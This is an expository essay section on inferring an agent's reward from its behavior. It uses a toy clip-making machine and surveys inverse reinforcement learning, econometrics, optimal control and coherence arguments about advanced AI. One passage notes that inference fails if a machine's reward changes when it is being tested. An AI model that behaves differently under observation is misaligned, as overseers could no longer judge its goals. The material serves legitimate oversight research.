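An observer can rule out more reward functions by asking for preferences as well as watching behavior. In a common method, a person sees two trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, and picks the better one. Skalse and colleagues model a person who usually picks the trajectory with the higher total reward but makes more mistakes when the totals are close.

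What the observer learns depends on which trajectories are compared. For example, the shaped version of "exactly ten" pays 1 for staying, −899 for expanding and 100 for each step in "many". For any complete run starting from "ten", the original and shaped rewards give the same total, so no number of comparisons between complete runs can distinguish them. Comparisons between fragments can, such as one step of staying in "ten" against one step of waiting in "many". At a temperature of 1, someone with the reward "exactly ten" prefers the step in "ten" 73% of the time, while someone with the shaped reward almost never does.

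| Unlimited data | What the data leave open | Separates "exactly ten" from its shaped version? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal agent | Optimality-preserving transformations | No |
| The policy of a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent, with known temperature | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards for unreachable transitions | No |
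| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |

The noise helps here because how often a person picks the worse fragment shows how much worse it is, whereas a person who never erred would reveal only the order. When actions have random results, the order may not be enough even to compute an optimal policy, because the agent has to know whether a possible gain is large enough to justify a risk. Preferences between lotteries over complete runs reveal the relative sizes of the differences between runs, even if the person never errs. They still don't determine the overall scale of the reward, shaping that doesn't change preferences over complete runs, or the rewards for unreachable transitions.

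These results assume unlimited data and an exactly correct model of the person's errors. They also concern the reward of whoever makes the comparisons. If the factory's engineers compare fragments, the observer learns what the engineers want from the machine. To learn the machine's own reward, the observer would need the machine to make the comparisons, which a machine that only bends wire can't do.

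Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of data together are less ambiguous than either alone if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. For example, the values of all actions determine the potential but not how reward is split between outcomes. Adding the total rewards of complete runs fixes that split, although those totals alone would not determine all of the potential. But most kinds of data from a single environment seem to have similar gaps.

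### The same problem in econometrics

Economists reached much the same results earlier. In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person repeatedly chooses among a few options, such as whether to retire this year, and an economist tries to infer the payoffs behind the choices. John Rust stated in 1994 that, in general, the choices don't identify these models. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, measured how much the choices leave undetermined.

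In these models, the randomness has a different source than in the soft-optimal agent. Each option's payoff includes a random shock that the person sees and the economist doesn't. The person always takes the best option, but the choices look random to the economist. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match those of a soft-optimal agent. Kang proves this equivalence and points out that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two.

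Hidden shocks widen the range of behavior that a full maximizer could produce. Without them, a maximizer could match the quantilizer that expands 25% of the time only by breaking ties in the right proportion. But if a hidden shock makes expanding the better choice on a random 25% of days, the maximizer can match the quantilizer while having a strict preference at every step. An observer who can't see the shock sees only that the agent expands 25% of the time.

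Magnac and Thesmar's main result, for a model with two periods, lists what an economist must fix before the choices determine the remaining payoffs:

- the discount factor
- the distribution of the shocks
- the current payoff of one reference option
- the value of that reference option in the next period

Once the economist fixes these assumptions, only one set of payoffs for the other options fits the data. Different assumptions give another set that fits equally well, so the economist can't tell from the choices which assumptions were right.

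Even the discount factor, which this section has held at 0.9, is an assumption of this kind. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's observation that for any forward-looking model, some model of a person who ignores the future fits the same choices. Abbring and Daljord (2020) report that empirical researchers usually fix the discount factor at some value. They also show that exclusion restrictions, a common remedy, don't in general determine a single value for it, although they have consequences that data can contradict.

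The assumed value of γ can change which rewards are consistent with the behavior. Under the toll reward, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.91 makes staying worth about 111 and expanding about 210, so the maximizer would expand. An observer who assumed γ = 0.91 would wrongly reject the toll reward for a machine that stays.

Kang (2026) restates the result in terms that both fields use. Two rewards on states and actions give the same soft-optimal policy in one environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend reward-identification results for finite sets of states and actions to much more general sets, including continuous ones. They also show that, for rewards built as weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations. Their measure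 of error excludes differences that leave the soft-optimal policy unchanged, so more demonstrations improve the estimate but don't remove the ambiguity.

Rawat and Rust count how many numbers are missing when a reward is inferred from a policy. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, a reward has |S| × |A| numbers, but a policy has only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The policy is therefore short by one number per state, which is also how many values a potential has. Econometricians usually supply the missing numbers by assuming the reward for one "anchor" action in each state.

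We can try this on the clip-maker that expands 25% of the time, treating it as soft-optimal with λ = 1. Suppose the observer sets the reward for staying in "ten" and for waiting in "many" to 0. The reward for expanding then comes out at 1.49. If the observer instead sets the reward for waiting in "many" to 1, the reward for expanding comes out at −7.51. Both reward functions fit the machine's behavior perfectly, though expanding seems desirable under the first and undesirable under the second.

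Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because the model can still match any behavior that gives every action some probability. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and can give wrong predictions about new situations, even when the fit is perfect. These views are compatible, but the second matters more for finding out what an agent wants. An anchor is most convincing when independent evidence supports it. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialized fiction, in which the researchers set the payoff of quitting to zero, which is plausible for a reader who just stops. For the clip-maker, the anchor in "many" would have to be the value of extra clips to the machine, which is what the observer was trying to find out.

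## What observing the agent in more environments settles

Rewards that produce the same behavior in one environment can produce different behavior in another. In the earlier example of the clip-maker with crossed wires, "stay" leads from "ten" to "many" and "expand" keeps the machine in "ten". The machine takes this swap into account when it chooses actions. The table shows three maximizers with γ = 0.9 that all stopped at ten clips before the swap.

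| Reward | Value of pressing "stay" (goes to "many") | Value of always pressing "expand" (keeps ten clips) | Where the machine ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly ten | 1 + 9 × 0 = 1 | 10 | "ten" |
| Toll | 10 + 9 × 100 = 910 | −8,010 | "many" |
| Policy-copying | 1 + 9 × 1 = 10 | 0 | "many" |

Only the machine that values having ten clips switches buttons to keep them. The toll machine can now reach "many" without the penalty of 801 for pressing "expand", so it does.

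The outcome would be different if the machine's toll applied to every route from "ten" to "many". After the swap, moving would be worth −801 + 900 = 99 and keeping ten clips would be worth 100, so this machine would behave like a maximizer of "exactly ten". Raising γ to 0.91 would distinguish the two, because the extra clips would then outweigh the toll. Some satisficers also pass the swap test. One with the reward "more clips" and a threshold of 8 will press "expand" to keep its ten clips if it considers that option first. The swap therefore rules out some rewards for a machine already known to be a maximizer, but it doesn't show that the machine is one.

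### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an experimenter can learn about a maximizer by choosing its environments. They assume that its reward depends only on the state. Some ambiguity, which they call representational, remains whatever environments the experimenter chooses. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it never changes the maximizer's choices. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either. They call the rest of the ambiguity experimental and show that the right environments can remove it.

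The method starts with a tournament to find the states with the highest and lowest rewards. The experimenter pairs up the states and gives the agent one action that keeps it where it is and another that moves it to the paired state. The agent's choice shows which state it prefers. One experiment can test all the pairs at once and halve the number of candidates, so finding the best of 1,000 states takes about ten experiments.

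Lotteries then measure the rewards of the other states. Suppose the clip-maker has a third state, "none", and the tournament has shown that "ten" is best and "none" is worst. Call their rewards 1 and 0. In "many", the machine can keep its clips forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to "none" with probability α and to "ten" otherwise. It is indifferent when R(many) = 1 − α. If it keeps its clips at α = 0.5, then R(many) is at least 0.5, and the next experiment uses α = 0.25. Ten rounds locate R(many) to within 0.001, which is enough to distinguish a machine that finds extra clips worthless from one that values "many" at 0.99. The original environment could not distinguish them. Each experiment can include a lottery for every state, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε.

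Real experimenters can't impose any dynamics they like, so Amin and Singh propose repeatedly choosing the environment that is guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining candidate reward functions. They tried this on 10 × 10 mazes in which the experimenter could only build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best method that used a single maze still had an average error of more than 5 on the square it estimated least accurately. An agent walking straight to the best square may pass through a lesser one without showing whether it values that square. New walls can force a choice between them, for example by putting the best square eleven steps away and the lesser one only four.

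### Two environments for a soft-optimal agent

A soft-optimal agent reveals more, because its choice probabilities show the sizes of its preferences. In one environment, the formula for its reward left the value v(s) of every state free. Cao and colleagues show that a second environment can remove this freedom. Suppose the agent has the same reward R(s, a) and the same known temperature λ in both environments, but the transitions or the discount factors differ. Writing the second environment's quantities with a tilde, the two formulas must give the same reward:

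λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] = λ log π̃(a|s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′)]

This is one linear equation for each state and action. The observer knows the policies and has to solve for v and ṽ. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. Their Theorem 2 states that the two policies then fix the reward up to an added constant, unless no reward fits them both.

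In a single environment, some reward function always fits the agent's policy. With two environments and at least two actions in every state, there are more independent conditions than unknowns, so for most pairs of policies no single reward function fits both. An observer who sees the agent in both environments can therefore find evidence against the assumption that it is soft-optimal with a fixed reward.

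Checking whether a pair of environments is value-distinguishing directly from the definition is difficult. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the definition into a test that a computer can run. Each state and action gives a row of a matrix, and each unknown value gives a column. With |S| states there are 2|S| columns, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For the clip-maker before and after the swap, the rows are:

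| State and action | v(ten) | v(many) | ṽ(ten) | ṽ(many) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ten", stay | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| "ten", expand | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "many", wait | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

No row is a combination of the others, so the rank is 3, as two states require. The swap therefore lets us choose between the anchors in the last section. All three rewards below make a soft-optimal machine with λ = 1 expand 25% of the time in the original environment, but lead to very different behavior after the swap.

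| R(ten, stay) | R(ten, expand) | R(many) | Chance of going to "many" before the swap | Chance after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.166 | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 1.49 | 0 | 25% | 0.00003% |
| 0 | −7.51 | 1 | 25% | 99.98% |

A machine that gets 1.49 for pressing "expand" can now press it forever without leaving "ten", while one that loses 7.51 by pressing it can now reach "many" without that loss. Because "many" offers only one action, this small example has no spare equation, and every possible chance of pressing "expand" after the swap fits exactly one reward, up to a constant. The observer would need a third environment to find behavior that no reward explains.

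Changing only the discount factor also works for the clip-maker, and Rolland and colleagues give the general condition for when it works. But a small change reveals little if the measurements are slightly off. The machine in the table's top row expands 25% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 24.3% at γ = 0.91. An observer who measured 25% both times would conclude that expanding has a reward 1.1 lower than staying, when the two rewards are equal. The same error after the swap would change the inferred difference by only about 0.01. Cao and colleagues warn that recovering a reward in practice depends on this sensitivity to error, and Rolland and colleagues show how large a safety margin the rank test needs when the observer has only estimates of the transitions.

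### Learning from a deadline

A deadline can substitute for extra environments, because a soft-optimal agent's choices change as the deadline approaches although its reward does not. On the clip-maker's last step, only immediate rewards matter, so the log-odds of staying equal [R(ten, stay) − R(ten, expand)]/λ. One step earlier, the odds also depend on the value of a final choice in "ten" compared with a final step in "many", so R(many) can be worked out from them. Two steps are therefore enough to identify the whole reward up to a constant.

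*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies this setting for environments without randomness. It proves that if the agent always starts in the same state, its behavior determines the total reward of every possible trajectory up to a constant. The observer can work out the reward of each action from these totals only if the trajectories are sufficiently varied. Cao and colleagues generalize the result to random transitions and describe a case where it fails. If the agent must alternate between two groups of states, adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other leaves its behavior unchanged.

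### Things the agent can't affect

Kim and colleagues also give an example in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The agent can't do anything to reach that state more often, so it acts as it would if all states were equally good.

Rolland and colleagues prove a broader version. They call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, as might be true of the weather or the demand for a firm's product. When the environment includes such a variable, we can't identify the reward no matter how many experts we observe. Suppose the clip-maker gets a bonus on days when wire is cheap. As long as the clip-maker can't affect the price, every policy earns the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't influence its behavior. If it later gained control of the price, the bonus could greatly change what it does.

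Predicting an agent's behavior in a particular new environment may not require knowing its full reward function. Rolland and colleagues show that observing experts in two environments is enough to predict behavior in a third if and only if observing an expert in the third would add no information about the reward. In a grid with random wind, observing four experts under different wind patterns was enough to compute optimal behavior under other patterns, even though the reward remained unidentified. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, observing two experts left the reward ambiguous until the researchers assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known features.

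### When data are limited

Recent work covers the case where the observer has to estimate the policy from limited data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the 1/n rate for the squared error in a reward's weights is essentially the best possible, at least when transitions are deterministic and the model of the agent is correct. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give error bounds for a single reward, which they select by least squares from those that fit. They state that selecting a representative this way doesn't resolve the underlying ambiguity.

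*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies learning a reward in one environment and using it in another, as when engineers record drivers on a test track and then deploy a car on city streets. The obvious method estimates the reward first and then treats it as known, so part of the estimation error carries over in direct proportion to the new problem. Solving both problems together cancels that part of the error, and tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the comparison. But both methods start by fixing an anchor for the reward, and more data can't correct a wrong anchor.

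*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds, such as a ranger planning patrols and a poacher. In some of these games, watching the follower respond to one fixed strategy is never enough to plan well, however long the leader watches. As with the clip-maker, varied experience matters more than the amount of data. If the leader varies its strategy to learn about the follower's reward, its shortfall from the best plan after K interactions is roughly proportional to 1/√K, so quadrupling the number of interactions roughly halves the shortfall. No method can do much better in general.

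### Rewards for transitions that never happened

Observing an agent in a second environment can teach us more about its reward, but data from the first may not let us predict its behavior in the second. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows how badly prediction can fail when the reward may depend on the next state as well as the state and action. For any reward that fits the data from the original environment, there is another that gives every action the same expected reward there, but gives each action whose effects differ in the new environment whatever expected reward we choose for it.

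The proof works with one state and action at a time. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the lists of probabilities of the next states in the two environments, and let r be the list of rewards for reaching them. The observer's data fix the average reward τ₁ · r, and the theorem requires τ₂ · r to equal the chosen number. Since the probabilities in each list add up to 1, two different lists can't be multiples of each other, so some r satisfies both equations.

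For the clip-maker, the reward for reaching "many" by pressing "stay" could have been anything before the swap, but afterwards it determines what the machine does. This is true even if the swap changes the dynamics only slightly. Suppose pressing "stay" in "ten" now leads to "many" 1% of the time. If the reward for remaining in "ten" is 1, a reward of −5,099 for moving to "many" makes the average 0.99 − 50.99 = −50. A different reward for that move can produce any other average, but a smaller change in the dynamics needs a more extreme reward.

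This result doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action, which Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues assume. With such rewards, potential shaping can still change the optimal behavior when the dynamics change. The shaped version of "exactly ten", with 1 for staying, −899 for expanding and 100 for each step in "many", matched the original reward perfectly before the swap. Afterwards, pressing "stay" is worth 1 + 900 = 901 under the shaped reward, so the machine goes to "many". If the shaping term instead follows the state the machine actually reaches, it has no effect on optimal behavior under any dynamics with the same γ. In that case, only a change in the discount factor could reveal it.

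For many tasks, the reward plausibly doesn't depend on the next state. But this assumption rules out the penalty for moving to "many" by any route, and that penalty could also explain a machine's restraint.

### What must stay the same between tests

The identification theorems also assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment. Otherwise, an observer could explain each policy with a different reward, and observing the second environment would not help identify either one. The assumption could fail if the experiment uses two machines with slightly different designs, or if the machine's reward depends on whether someone is testing it. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent while its environment changes, which avoids comparing different agents but still requires the reward to stay fixed.

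The agent also has to know about the change and adapt to it. A maximizer of "exactly ten" that doesn't know about the crossed wires will press "stay" and end up in "many", just like a machine with the policy-copying reward. The observer would mistake the maximizer's ignorance for a different goal.

Finally, the observer must know the planner. The theorems assume that the agent is a maximizer, or that it is soft-optimal with a known temperature. This is a serious limitation for judging mildness, because the observer is trying to find out how hard the agent optimizes.

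### Temperature and the size of the reward

Even an observer who knows that the agent is soft-optimal can't learn its temperature from its behavior. The soft-optimal policy comes from these equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/λ)

where the sum runs over the actions available in s. Write q for Q/λ and u for V/λ. Dividing the first two equations by λ gives

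q(s, a) = R(s, a)/λ + γE[u(s′)]

u(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, a))

and the policy becomes exp(q(s, a) − u(s)). The reward and the temperature now appear only as the ratio R/λ. Multiplying both by ten therefore leaves the policy unchanged, whatever the transitions and the discount factor. No collection of environments can separate them.

Suppose the clip-maker has one last choice, and staying has a reward 2 higher than expanding. At λ = 1 it stays with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. If the gap is 20 and λ is 10, the probability is the same. One could describe the second machine as pursuing larger stakes more weakly than the first, but the two would behave identically in every experiment described so far.

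When the temperature is unknown, Cao and colleagues' theorem therefore determines the reward only up to scale and an added constant, the same ambiguity that Amin and Singh consider harmless. Hao and colleagues set the temperature in the original environment to 1 and measure rewards in units of that temperature. This is reasonable for predicting behavior, because every choice of units gives the same prediction. They can still compare the temperature in the new environment with the original one, provided the reward stays the same.

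Whether the two clip-makers differ in mildness depends on whether their rewards have a scale apart from their behavior. If a reward is only a summary of choices, there may be no difference to find. But if an engineer can inspect the reward function inside each machine, the difference is real. Suppose the engineer subtracts 5 from the reward for expanding in both machines. The gap of 2 becomes 7, and that machine now stays 99.9% of the time. The gap of 20 becomes 25, and that machine, with λ = 10, stays only 92% of the time. The test separates the machines because it changes each reward by a known amount in that machine's own units. A fine in dollars wouldn't do the same unless the engineer already knew how much a dollar changed each machine's reward.

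## Policies that stop being optimal when rewards are restricted

The toll reward explains why a machine that is rewarded for extra clips might still stop at ten, but only by penalizing the act of expanding. An observer who doesn't allow such penalties has to reject it. Stricter limits on what a reward may depend on exclude more rewards, and under some limits, some policies are optimal only for rewards that make every policy optimal.

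### When only the final state has value

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, LessWrong, 2024) covers a very strict restriction, in which the agent's only reward is the value, v, of the state it ends in. The environment is deterministic and runs for a fixed number of steps, T, and the policy may depend on the time as well as the state. If v is the same for every final state, every policy is optimal, just as under a constant reward. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in this trivial case.

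The simplest example is an agent that always stays where it is, although it could move from any state to any other at every step. Take two states, A and B. Starting from A, the agent ends in A when it could have ended in B, so its policy is optimal only if v(A) ≥ v(B). The same argument starting from B gives v(B) ≥ v(A), so the two values must be equal. Since A and B could be any two states, all final states must have the same value.

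We can find every policy of this kind by drawing arrows between the final states. Suppose that at some step the policy moves to A when it could have moved to B. Let X be the final state the policy reaches from A, and Y the one it reaches from B. We then draw an arrow from X to Y. The policy is optimal only if v(X) ≥ v(Y), because the agent could have reached Y instead of X. Conversely, if v satisfies the inequality for every arrow, no single departure from the policy leads to a final state with higher v, so the policy is optimal.

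The policies that are optimal only when all final states have equal value are exactly those whose arrows lead from every final state to every other, directly or through other states. If the arrows do this, then v(X) ≥ v(Y) and v(Y) ≥ v(X) for every pair, so all the values are equal. If instead no chain of arrows leads from some state X to some state Y, we can assign 0 to X and every state reachable from X, and 1 to the rest, including Y. No arrow then leads from a state with value 0 to a state with value 1, so the policy is optimal even though the values differ.

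### A clip-maker that never moves

Suppose again that the clip-maker can return from "many" by melting down the extra clips. It has four possible rules for its last step.

| In "ten" | In "many" | Final state | Optimal only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | melt | "ten" | v(ten) ≥ v(many) |
| expand | wait | "many" | v(many) ≥ v(ten) |
| stay | wait | the state it was already in | v(ten) = v(many) |
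| expand | melt | the state it was not in | v(ten) = v(many) |

The machine in the third row does nothing. Its behavior rules out "exactly ten", "more clips", and any other reward that values a final state with ten clips differently from one with many. A maximizer of "exactly ten", for example, would melt the extra clips. So when only the final state counts, a machine that works to get back to ten clips looks more like a maximizer than one that does nothing.

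Inertia can therefore be evidence about the planner if the observer already knows that the machine's reward depends on the final number of clips. Suppose ten clips are worth 10 and many are worth 19. An inert machine that starts with ten gets 9 less than it could have, so it isn't a maximizer. It might be a satisficer with a threshold of 8 that considers doing nothing first, or it might be jammed, and its behavior doesn't show which.

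The conclusion weakens gradually if the agent is only approximately optimal. As johnswentworth points out, if a policy always comes within ε of the best result, conflicting choices between two states show that their values differ by at most ε. A penalty for moving has a similar effect. If the machine loses 1 unit of reward each time it expands or melts its clips, inertia is optimal whenever the two final values differ by at most 1.

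If a maximizer never leaves "ten", recordings of it show only that v(ten) ≥ v(many), and only if they run to the end. The earlier machine, which stays for 99 steps and expands on the hundredth, perfectly maximizes "more clips" if only the hundredth state counts. It could get the extra clips at any time, so waiting did not reduce its reward. Under this kind of goal, staying at "ten" for 99 steps is not evidence of mildness.

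Uncertainty causes a more serious problem. The theorem leaves it out, which johnswentworth calls the most important way in which the theorem is a toy. Suppose the clip-maker can't see its clips. It has one button that does nothing and another that switches it from "ten" to "many" or back, and it knows only that it started in "ten" with probability 0.6. If it values exactly ten clips, doing nothing succeeds 60% of the time and switching once succeeds 40% of the time. So it does nothing in either state, although it strictly prefers "ten". An observer who could see the clips and applied the theorem would wrongly conclude that it was indifferent between the two states.

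The theorem also excludes fewer policies than the example might suggest. Suppose there are ten states, and the agent can move between any two of them at every step. Only its last move matters, because it can still reach every final state then. A rule for the last move assigns a destination to each state, so there are 10¹⁰ possible rules. A rule is optimal if every destination it uses has the highest value. States it never uses as destinations can have lower values, so only a rule that uses all ten states as destinations requires all the values to be equal. There are 10! = 3,628,800 such rules, or fewer than 4 in every 10,000.

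An observer can exclude far more by assuming that no two final states are equally good. Then only ten of the 10¹⁰ rules are optimal for any such reward function, and each of them sends the agent to the same final state from everywhere. Most of the theorem's power to exclude policies in this environment would come from that assumption.

### Gentle controllers

Decades earlier, control engineers had also found that whether a rule is optimal for some cost depends on what the cost may include. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find all the costs for which a given control rule is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with a single control variable, assuming a linear rule and a quadratic cost with constant coefficients.

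A simple example shows why some rules stop being optimal. Let x be the number of clips the clip-maker has beyond ten. Suppose this surplus grows at a rate equal to x without intervention, but a controller removes clips at the rate u = kx. The surplus then shrinks for any k above 1. The penalty is the total over time of qx² + u², where q ≥ 0 is the weight on the surplus relative to the effort of removing it.

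Starting from a surplus of 1, the total of x² is 1/(2(k − 1)) and the total of u² is k²/(2(k − 1)).

| k | Total squared surplus | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

The gentler controller does worse on both counts, because the surplus shrinks more slowly and the controller has to work for longer, so no choice of q can make it optimal. For any q above 0, the best k is 1 + √(1 + q), which is more than 2. An observer who knew the cost had this form could therefore tell from behavior alone that a controller with k = 1.5 was not minimizing it.

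Kalman showed that, in general, a stable rule is optimal if and only if the absolute value of its "return difference" is at least one at all frequencies. The return difference measures how much feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components. In the clip example, it equals k − 1 for very slow variations. The gentle controller fails the test because its value is 0.5.

A slightly broader class of costs removes the restriction. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear system whose control depends only on the current state is optimal for some quadratic cost that includes a product of state and control. For the gentle controller, one such cost is (u − 1.5x)², which is zero when the controller follows its rule and positive otherwise, so it is a quadratic version of the policy-copying reward. It expands to u² − 3xu + 2.25x²,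 whose middle term is the product that Kalman's costs leave out. Kreindler and Jameson also showed that if the cost can depend on how fast the control changes, sufficiently smooth linear controllers with internal dynamics are optimal too.

A gentle controller is therefore wasteful if the cost has only separate terms for surplus and effort, but optimal if the cost can also penalize particular combinations of them through an xu term. Whether its gentleness is evidence against full optimization depends on that term, which an observer can't infer from the controller's behavior.

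### Impatient economies

The discount factor can matter as much as the form of the reward in determining which policies can be optimal. In a standard model of economic growth, a policy gives next period's capital stock as a function of the current stock, and payoffs have diminishing returns. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that any twice differentiable policy, even one that makes the capital stock fluctuate chaotically, is optimal in some model of this kind if the discount factor is small enough.

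A simple construction shows where the discount factor comes in. Let θ(x) be the next stock that the policy chooses when the current stock is x, and let

F(x, y) = yθ(x) − y²/2 − Lx²/2

where y is the next stock and L is a positive constant. For each x, F is largest when y = θ(x). Call this largest value U(x), and let the payoff for one period be F(x, y) − γU(y). The payoff plus the discounted value of the next stock is then F(x, y) − γU(y) + γU(y) = F(x, y). So U gives the value of each stock, and θ is the optimal policy.

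So far, the construction works for any γ below 1, like the recipe that started from an arbitrary value Ψ(s) for each state. But diminishing returns require the payoff to be concave, meaning that its graph curves downward in every direction. A large L helps make it curve downward in the x direction. But L also appears in −γU(y) as the term +γLy²/2, which curves upward in the y direction, so γ has to be small. For stocks between 0 and 1, the policy θ(x) = 4x(1 − x) is well known for producing chaos. With L = 36, the payoff constructed for this policy is concave at γ = 0.01, which means a reward one period away counts for a hundredth as much as a reward now.

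Few people are that impatient if a period is a year. An economist who accepts this can reject this explanation of an erratic policy. Boldrin and Montrucchio give bounds on the discount factors for which such indeterminacy is possible, and the economist can compare these bounds with other evidence about patience.

johnswentworth draws a general claim from the toy theorem that if a system making inconsistent choices is a maximizer, its short-range objectives must dominate. The growth result fits this claim, since a very small γ is one way for short-range objectives to dominate. The toy theorem can exclude policies only because it takes the opposite extreme and puts all the value at the end.

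### Sets of policies that no reward picks out

Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Their result mostly concerns sets of policies. Any single deterministic policy is still optimal for some reward, such as the policy-copying reward, if we compare policies from every state.

Suppose a designer wants the clip-maker with a way back to settle on one number of clips and doesn't care which. The acceptable policies are "stay in ten, melt in many" and "expand in ten, wait in many". If both are optimal, staying and expanding must be equally good in "ten", and melting and waiting must be equally good in "many". Never changing the number of clips is then optimal too, and so is switching back and forth forever. The designer can make either acceptable policy the only optimal one, but no reward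 makes both optimal without the other two. Abel and colleagues compare this pattern to the logical function XOR, because the agent has to keep the number of clips the same in one state and change it in the other.

Some sets become expressible if the acceptable policies only have to be better than the rest, without being equally good. Suppose everything except endless switching is acceptable. Making the three acceptable policies exactly optimal would make endless switching optimal as well. But a reward of −1 for expanding or melting and 0 for staying or waiting separates them at γ = 0.9:

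| Policy | Value from "ten" | Value from "many" |
|---|---|---|
| stay, wait | 0 | 0 |
| stay, melt | 0 | −1 |
| expand, wait | −1 | 0 |
| expand, melt | −10 | −10 |

A satisficer that accepts any policy worth at least −1 from both states could follow any of the first three but not the fourth. A maximizer with this reward would follow only the first.

An observer might therefore be able to tell a maximizer from a satisficer by watching many copies of one machine. Suppose some copies return to ten clips, some go to many, some do nothing, and none keeps switching. If they are all maximizers with the same reward, then all four policies, including endless switching, must be optimal for it, and no copy keeps switching only because of how the copies break ties. The satisficer hypothesis explains the same behavior without that coincidence. But this evidence comes from the variation between copies,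 and it disappears if the copies might have different rewards.

Abel and colleagues found that inexpressible sets aren't rare. They sampled random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some sets had no suitable reward. Fewer sets were expressible when their policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

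### Is "it maximizes some utility" an empty claim?

What a reward may depend on is also central to a dispute about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent, which roughly means that they choose as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. A utility function plays the same role as a reward function but can score whole outcomes or histories. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah summarizes the supporting arguments as follows: if an agent violates expected utility theory, some other strategy never does worse than the agent's own and is certain to do better in at least one situation.

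Many people took this to show that advanced AI will pursue goals. Shah objects that coherence excludes too little to support that conclusion. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Ronny Fernandez sets out the objection in steps in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function doesn't imply being goal-directed. Fernandez calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo also judged Shah broadly correct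 but found the issue more complex. Ngo later doubted the post's two definitions, though not its main point.

In reply, johnswentworth argues that coherence has always concerned utility over some specific set of things, such as final states, rather than over anything at all. He compares this to electric fields. For any field, some arrangement of charges would produce it, so an observer who knows nothing about the charges can't rule out any field. In a vacuum, which has no charges, far fewer fields are possible.

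These two positions are compatible. A machine that maximizes a utility function over histories could behave in any way, but one that maximizes a final value that distinguishes ten clips from many cannot stay inert. johnswentworth notes that Shah knew the slogan about all behavior was misleading in isolation and was using it to make a different point. Whether advanced agents will have utilities of the restricted kind is still disputed, and the toy theorem doesn't address that.

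A reader makes this objection in a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. The reader grants that a maximizer from the restricted class would be more worrying, but asks why a superintelligence should come from that class. The reader also accuses people of switching between a weak claim, that an agent's behavior can be represented as maximizing a utility function, and a strong one, that the agent works like a maximizer internally. This seems right as an objection to using the theorem to predict what AI will be like, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

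Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, offers a possible reason to expect agents to enter the restricted class. Even if coherence arguments exclude no behavior, they may describe a pressure that makes agents more goal-directed over time. In the clip-maker example, a satisficer with the reward "more clips" is 9 points short of what it could get, so it could gain by changing. The toll machine already gets as much as it can from its reward, and so does an inert machine that values all outcomes equally. Pressure to stop losing reward could therefore turn the satisficer into a maximizer, but it gives the toll machine no reason to drop the toll and care only about final clips. To expect that change, we would need a further reason to think that agents with rewards for outcomes will outcompete or replace the others.

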